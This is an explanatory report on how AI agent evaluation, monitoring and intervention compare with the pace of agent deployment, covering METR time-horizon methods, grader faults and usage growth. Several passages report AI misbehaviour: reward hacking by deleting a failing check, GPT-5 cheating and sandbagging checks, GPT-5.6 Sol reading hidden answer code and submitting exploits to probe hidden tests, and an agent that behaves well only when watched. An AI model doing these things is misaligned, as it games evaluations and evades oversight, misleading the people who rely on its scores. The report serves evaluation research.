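# Can the testing of AI agents keep pace with their deployment, and how can monitoring and intervention match it?

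## What does it mean to test an AI agent, and to keep pace?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes many actions in sequence without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Instead of stopping after one answer as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, run programs, search the web or send messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, and may carry on for hours. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and do research.

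An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their own agents, as do a few outside organizations, such as the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Testing takes time, and so does inventing new tests once the old ones become too easy. New models come out every few months, so a company may release an agent, or give it new powers, before anyone knows well what it can do. More then depends on monitoring, which means inspecting the agent's actions as it works, and on intervention, which means blocking, pausing, stopping or reversing those actions.

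People in the field still disagree about what "agent" means. *Agentic AI Evaluation*, the home page of a Brookings research project, gives a common definition: models that perceive their context, set and update goals, plan, and act through tools. Looser definitions require only tool use, and stricter ones also require the system to keep learning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop of over 40 experts, advises treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do and how it can fail. Testers can answer those questions without first agreeing on whether the system is an agent.

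### One agent and one broken login

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a worked example. The agent must fix a program that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty.

By itself, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. When the model writes a request to read a file, the scaffold fetches the file, adds it to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. Anthropic points out that any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together. For testing purposes, the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent.

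Suppose the agent reads the login code, edits a file, runs some tests and reports that the fault is gone. The transcript is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and the outcome is the state of the program afterwards. The transcript may end with the agent reporting success even though the program still accepts an empty password at login.

A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic's example uses several graders to show the range. Two short programs try to log in with an empty password and with no password, and the agent passes only if both attempts are rejected. Other programs scan the new code for flaws, look in the security log for a blocked attempt, and check that the agent read the code, edited it and ran the tests. A second language model scores the quality of the code against written criteria. Most real coding evaluations use only the test programs and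 the quality score. Programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Model graders handle varied answers better but need regular checks against human judgment. Human experts are the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive.

A faulty grader or task can make a test score misleading. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public set of tasks that ask agents to reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

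A task suite is a fixed collection of such tasks, each with its way of scoring. Anthropic thinks 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are plenty for a team starting to test its own product. Comparing the world's best models takes more tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, reports that the suite METR used until late 2026 had 228 tasks.

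### Four things a test can measure

The most familiar thing to test is ability, such as whether the agent can fix the login at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running measurements, expresses ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. An ability score is best read as a lower bound, because a clumsy scaffold or a faulty grader can hide ability, as on CORE-Bench. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could do harm needs an upper bound.

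Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or a similar task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Anthropic calls these pass@k and pass^k. At p = 75% and k = 3, they are 98% and 42%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, while pass^k matters to a shop whose agent handles refunds.

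Those formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in real test suites the chance varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each inconsistent task, its average success rate would be 50%, and its chance of three successes in a row on a random task would be 37.5%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row.

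A test can also look for a tendency to misbehave. An agent that is able to mend the login might instead delete the check that fails. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. The outcome may look fine, so someone has to read the transcript. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* notes that a drop in the pass rate is not enough to tell whether the agent was overconfident or forgot to run the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a higher-stakes case. Before the release of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also turned up many cases of cheating. Both behaviors distort ability scores, which come out too low if a model hides its skill and too high if it cheats.

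Rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out by testing. Suppose 1,000 runs contain no sabotage. The true rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would still find none about one time in twenty. An agent with a 0.3% rate that does a million jobs a month would commit sabotage about 3,000 times.

To test the strength of safeguards, testers assume that the agent, or someone steering it, is trying to do damage, and they play the attacker to see whether the protections around it hold. This is called red-teaming. METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own internal agents. Such tests are needed even when the model itself behaves well. Tabassi and colleagues report that agentic systems that do well on safety benchmarks for the model often fail under red-teaming, because an attacker can also go through the scaffold, the tools or the interface.

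How much each kind of test matters depends on how capable the agent is. If an agent is too weak to do serious harm, a good test of its abilities can be enough to justify releasing it. Once it is capable of serious harm, the case for release has to rest on its reliability, tendencies and safeguards, which are harder to measure.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's account of its testing procedure shows what takes time. The staff first get access to the model. If it is not yet public, they set up controls on who may use it and work out the quirks of a new interface. If anyone can download its weights, they look for a hosting company that runs the model correctly. The company must also retain no data, because METR's tasks are private. A task that leaks into training data no longer shows whether a model can solve something new.

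They then tune the agent on a small set of practice tasks. They pick a scaffold, which may be a research tool or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They don't use the final tasks in this step, because a scaffold tuned on them would make the agent look better than it is.

The main test comes next. It consists of six independent runs of every task, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs. Six runs of all 228 tasks would make 1,368, so either the figure is rough or some tasks are left out. At an hour each, 1,000 runs would take six weeks one after another. In parallel, they should in theory take about a day, but staff often have to restart because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or a task needs fixing.

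Staff then have to review the results. They search for reward hacking using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens, since one that ran out may have failed a task it could have finished. Several reviewers go through the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The analysis begins only after these checks. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and uses the curve to estimate the time horizon.

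The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Even if all goes well, only about a day of that is running time, so faster computers would save little. The rest is spent setting up, repairing and checking, and METR says it is working to shorten that time.

### Testing, monitoring and intervention

A test before release harms nobody, and the tester can repeat it after every change to the agent. But the test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Monitoring covers what users actually do, but, in Anthropic's words, "problems reach users before you know about them".

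The login agent shows how testing, monitoring and intervention divide the work. Tests might establish that it fixes nine in ten such faults and leaves the checks alone. A customer then runs it on a machine that also holds the payroll, a setup none of the tests covered, and the agent opens the payroll file. A monitor may flag this, but a person or program must still intervene by removing the agent's access, stopping the run or restoring the old code. Developers can then add the incident to the task suite and test the next version on it before release.

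Monitoring and intervention also have to happen much faster than testing. A test can take two weeks if the release waits for it, but a monitor has to catch an agent while it is still working. Tabassi and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can review or intervene. If a person doesn't read the flag about the payroll file until the next morning, they can only clean up afterward.

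Anthropic compares the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops a failure that slips through a hole in another. This works as long as the holes are in different places. An agent that behaved well whenever it recognised that it was being inspected might get past both tests and monitors.

### Keeping pace

Whether testing keeps pace depends on how long agents' abilities take to double, how much time passes between releases, how long a test takes to run, and how long a new test takes to build.

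For the first, ability here means the time horizon. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed it doubling about every seven months over the previous six years. The doubling time has since shortened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at about four months in the chart before METR's November 2026 update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months for the latest models and credits the figure to the news site The Information. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

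One example of the interval between releases is the two and a half months between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Running a test takes one to two weeks under METR's procedure. The time needed to build a new test is the hardest to estimate. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, a larger suite in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). These releases were about ten months apart, but METR did other work in between, so the gaps show how often new suites have arrived and are only a rough guide to the labour each one took.

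Testing keeps pace if two conditions hold. The first is that a test finishes before the agent goes into wide use, and well before the next release replaces it. A two-week test fits easily into the two and a half months between one developer's releases. But an outside tester has to cover every developer, and if five of them release at that rate, a new model arrives about every two weeks. METR says it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Strictly, a new scaffold or permission also counts as a release, because it makes a different agent. If the outside tester gets access only on release day, the public will have used the agent for two weeks by the time even a quick test ends.

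The other condition is that a new suite is ready before the old one stops being informative. A suite's useful life is roughly the doubling time multiplied by the number of times the best agent's horizon must double to reach the longest tasks the suite can measure. If the horizon doubles every four months and those tasks are eight times as long as the present horizon, the suite lasts three doublings, or a year, so a replacement that takes ten months to build is ready in time. If the tasks are only four times as long, the old suite lasts eight months, which leaves a two-month gap. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite needs tasks almost seven times as long as the best agent can manage on its release date to last the ten months it takes to build a replacement.

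If testing fails the first condition, people use an agent for some weeks before the result arrives. Failing the second is worse, because even a tester with unlimited time could run the whole suite without finding an upper limit to what the agent can do.

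## How fast are agents being put to use, and how much are they left to do alone?

A two-week test finishes in time only if the agent takes longer than two weeks to reach wide use. One agent released in 2026 had millions of users within about three weeks, and the newest consumer agents can use their owners' email, passwords and payment accounts.

### Agents with access to people's accounts

On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email, books travel and buys things. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them use it every day, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get the payment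 company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected.

Internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from around the start of October, showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week. That counts only people who used the agent, not everyone who set it up, but it is still far more use than any test can imitate. A thousand test runs without a failure can miss a failure rate of 0.3%. If 2.5 million people each gave Muse one task a day, that rate would mean 7,500 failures a day.

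OpenAI launched a similar product, Dots, on September 29. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working after its owner closes the app. It can also act unprompted. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a higher internet bill and looks for a better deal. At first, individuals could get Dots only on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. When Ortiz (2026) asked why in *Dots opens up*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people use them.

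The limited launch lasted nine weeks. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents this move as part of the company's competition with Meta. OpenAI also turned Dots on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan. OpenAI has publicly said that better efficiency made the expansion possible, although a small launch can work as a real test.

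Dots gained new abilities at the same time. They can now sign in to websites through a password manager and, for Plus subscribers in the US, make purchases with the owner's approval. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Each of these abilities needs testing, just as a new release would.

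### Coding agents at work

OpenAI's Codex began as a programming agent and now does office work as well. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. At that rate, the number of users doubles about every two months. The time horizon was doubling about every four months, so use was growing roughly twice as fast as ability.

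Codex users were still a minority outside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to mid-June and found that fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with company accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI.

The later numbers are larger and harder to interpret. In June OpenAI counted just over 5 million weekly Codex users, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers, in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By mid-October the count was above 40 million, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But that count also included users of ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, which OpenAI had begun counting together with Codex in July. Another Chinese article, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), notes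 that OpenAI did not explain what made a user "active". OpenAI was also giving away extra use each time the count passed another million, which must have raised it.

An outside estimate shows slower growth than OpenAI's own figures. In August OpenAI announced 20 million users, about a month after announcing 10 million. The tracking firm TickerTrends, cited in 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), put Codex's growth at 20.8% over the four weeks to August 10. At that rate, doubling would take about 15 weeks. TickerTrends put the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 5.2%. OpenAI and TickerTrends may not be counting the same thing, and The Next Web notes that no independent party has verified the usage figures in OpenAI's June study. The evidence is good enough to show that use is growing, but not how fast it has grown recently.

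The release of GPT-5.6 on July 9 shows how little time a tester can have. OpenAI announced 6 million users of its agents on July 12 and 9 million on July 16. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that between those dates, OpenAI's engineers coped with demand by cutting the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. A test like METR's that started on release day would probably still have been running when the count reached 9 million, and some of its runs might have used a setup that customers no longer had.

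### How long agents run by themselves

The best evidence on how closely people watch their agents, which user counts don't show, comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on millions of interactions from two sources in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could study whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use mostly for programming. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, covers thousands of customers, but there the researchers could study only individual tool calls, such as one command or one email. Claude classified the data to protect privacy, so the categories are a model's judgments.

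A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users gave Claude smaller jobs.

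Anthropic argues that agents could already handle more independence than users were giving them. If ability were the limit, one would expect turn lengths to jump with each new model, but they rose smoothly. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR's estimated time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, far longer than the 45-minute turns, is weaker evidence because it measures how long tasks take humans, and Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two directly.

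If Anthropic is right, people can leave agents to work alone for longer even if no new model is released. Testing that starts when a developer announces a release could miss that change.

OpenAI's later figures show people giving agents longer tasks. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour. The share was 25.6% for work of more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues report that this second share had grown almost tenfold since the start of the year. However, a model estimated the task lengths, one long request is enough for a user to be counted, and asking for a day's work doesn't mean that Codex completed it.

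People also run several agents at once. About half of Codex users ran more than one task at the same time on a given day, up from under a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*. By June, the most active 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. A person who spent an entire eight-hour day checking 60 hours of work would have eight minutes for each hour of it.

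### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can instead set it to approve every action automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

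That is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone is watching. The interruptions were also mostly practical. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. We can't tell from a 9% interruption rate whether users were paying attention in the other 91% of turns, or would have noticed an agent opening a payroll file.

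Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong.

Among API customers, too, humans were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones, and 73% across all tasks. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

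All this data predates Muse and Dots, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code and restore an earlier version if it fails, but a shopper whose agent buys the wrong $200 item has fewer ways to check and undo the work. Zuckerberg's figures give the size of Muse's purchases but not how often anyone checked them first.

### Few agents come with published safety tests

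The AI Agent Index is a public survey of 30 prominent agents, and its latest edition covers information available up to the end of 2025. Seven researchers used only public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person checked every entry. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields. Safety was one of the areas where these gaps were concentrated, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

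According to heise online's *AI agents*, developers had published no results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents. Four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy came with published safety assessments.

Some developers surely test more than they publish, but a customer deciding whether to give an agent access to the company's files can't use unpublished results. Leon Staufer, the lead author of the update, says many developers publish safety work on the underlying language model but little or nothing on the agent they build from it.

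### How often new models arrive

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in about February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in about April, according to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). GPT-5.6 followed on July 9, GPT-6 Astra came out by September, and OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. These five models came an average of about eight weeks apart over seven to eight months, or less if the list is missing a release.

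Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 a few days before GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI therefore released at least five models in the twelve weeks from July 9. Testing them one at a time would have taken an outside tester five to ten weeks, leaving two to seven weeks for models from Google, Meta and the Chinese developers.

A release can speed up deployment even if the new model isn't the strongest. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September event, describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. A company could run about five times as much agent work on the same budget. Several of the 25 announcements that day changed what agents can do without introducing a new model. For example, Codex tasks now continue in the cloud after the user shuts the laptop, and outside developers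 can build agents that operate a computer.

### Use that nobody counts

OpenAI also open-sourced the scaffold behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots at the September event. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A person who builds an agent this way may not appear in any company's user figures, and no developer sees what the agent does.

Outsiders can see only part of how AI companies use agents themselves. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, and Anthropic said in May that Claude was completing over 80% of the company's code. These are unusual workplaces, with cheap access and expert users. They can also put an agent to work before its public release, so a test timed to the release may come too late for them.

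The number of tool calls gives only limited information about the agents that Anthropic's customers build. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it can't tell how long those agents run by themselves. It also can't tell whether a person reviews the result afterward, or whether a financial trade that Claude orders is real or simulated.

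## How is the length of task an agent can do measured, and where does the measure run out?

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so it doesn't show how long an agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so an agent might finish in one hour a task that takes a person five.

### Timing the people

For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the task and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

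METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

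METR times people who have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. This makes an agent's time horizon look longer than it would if METR timed experienced staff on their own projects.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

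### From passes and failures to a curve

METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. It uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from one hour to two.

Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Rearranged to remove the logarithms, it is

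p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR fits h and β to the agent's passes and failures. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight to keep that family from dominating the result.

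The same formula, solved for t, gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), quotes METR's original report on GPT-5 as giving horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.81. With that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

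Those two numbers determine the whole curve. GPT-5 should succeed on about 26% of eight-hour tasks. Its 90% horizon should be about nine minutes, and its 99% horizon about 29 seconds. A user who wants 99% success instead of 50% would have to give the agent tasks about 280 times shorter.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons and would not endorse the 29-second figure. To measure a 99% horizon properly, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result far more. If one short task in a hundred has a broken grader, a perfect agent passes only 99% of them, and its 99% horizon depends mostly on the broken grader.

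The answer also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of maths problems meant to be solved with a computer. It describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems. It also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, as it would if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves give similar model rankings and similar 50% horizons.

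The exponential and logistic curves differ much more at high success rates. An exponential curve with the same 50% horizon as GPT-5 would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's 25, and the 99% horizon at about two minutes, four times the logistic figure.

Agents sometimes fail even very easy tasks, and these failures on short tasks can raise their measured ability on long ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. To show the effect, Barry took the results of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and counted every attempt on a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

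METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If so, we know roughly how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not its current length, which a company needs to know when deciding whether an agent may spend customers' money.

### How the suite ran out

In January 2026, when the best agents were already close to the limits of its task suite, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest relied on estimates.

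On the new suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The top of the interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, compared with 4.4 times on the old suite. The new tasks made the estimate more precise, but METR noted that the latest models still failed relatively few of them.

Changing the tasks also changed the scores of unchanged models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. Horizons are therefore comparable only within the same suite of tasks.

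Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She attributed the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could solve almost all of it.

To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls. METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling the tasks many times and refitting the curve to each sample. When a sample leaves out some of the hard tasks, the curve has barely begun to fall by the end of the suite, and the estimated 50% point is far beyond it. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation.

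METR needed more long tasks. Running the existing tasks more often would not have helped much, because repeated attempts usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of agent-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, while a model that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%.

A few tasks could change a model's measured horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

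Training on the public tasks could explain Opus 4.6's high scores, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Barry considers the scores legitimate, because the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising code and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that. Even if the scores are legitimate, removing five tasks shortened the model's time horizon by almost five hours.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian describe Mythos Preview as the last model added to the original chart.

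The next problem was cheating. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its early submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

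A run in which the agent cheats gives no evidence about whether it could have done the task honestly. METR's estimate of the time horizon is lower if it counts such runs as failures than if it counts them as successes. METR said the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these runs. Longer tasks alone would not solve this, because an agent can cheat on those too.

### How long a suite lasts

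With D for the doubling time, T for the longest task length that a suite can measure reliably, and h for the best agent's present horizon, the rule for a suite's useful life becomes

useful life = D × log2(T/h)

For Opus 4.5, the horizon h was 320 minutes. To reach the suite's limit of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, it had to triple, which takes 1.58 doublings, or about 5.7 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the horizon should have reached the limit in mid-May 2026. METR posted its warning on May 8.

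The match depends partly on hindsight. METR announced the 16-hour limit only when a model had come close to it, and the figure of 3.6 months dates from November 2026. In January, METR had three doubling times to choose from: 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days for the trend since 2023, and 89 days for the trend since 2024. With the same 16-hour limit, these predict useful lives of about ten, seven and five months.

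The uncertainty in the horizon matters even more. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the suite had nine months left if Opus 4.5's true horizon was 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, but only about six weeks if it was 729 minutes. A tester planning when to replace the suite could not have known which estimate was closer.

The formula also shows why adding longer tasks keeps the measure usable for only a little longer. Raising the limit from 16 hours to 32 adds one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Raising it again to 64 hours adds another 3.6 months, though the new tasks take a person four times as long as those at the original limit.

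### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler found the doubling time steadier than the horizons because scaling all of METR's human times by the same factor changes only the horizons. If those times are all twice as long as they should be, horizons of two and four hours should really be one and two. The second is still double the first, so the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data. Suppose the ten-minute tasks have the right times, but the ten-hour tasks would take ordinary experts twenty hours. Progress from the ten-minute tasks to the ten-hour tasks would then be counted as 5.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be about 3.4 months.

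The time one person takes on a task is also a very noisy measure of its length. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily have a true length of anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

This kind of noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the highest values in any noisy list tend to be overestimates. Barry's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out either no change or a 60% drop.

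METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, but the people who failed might have needed much longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Because the other correction lowers horizons, it is unclear whether the published ones are too long or too short.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
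| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Leave out the public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | METR |
| Cap human times at eight hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down about 30% for the best models, very uncertain | METR |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
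| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

METR also made a mistake in its fitting procedure, which until March 3, 2026 penalized steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. Barry nevertheless finds that most reasonable choices leave the horizons inside METR's published intervals. He regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals already allow for it.

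The trend is steadier than the individual horizons, but it also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 20%. That is twice the largest change ErnestScribbler found by changing the human times.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted it to results from 26 models. The spline predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, by all 12 measures they used.

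The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for an agent than a 2-minute one, but a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

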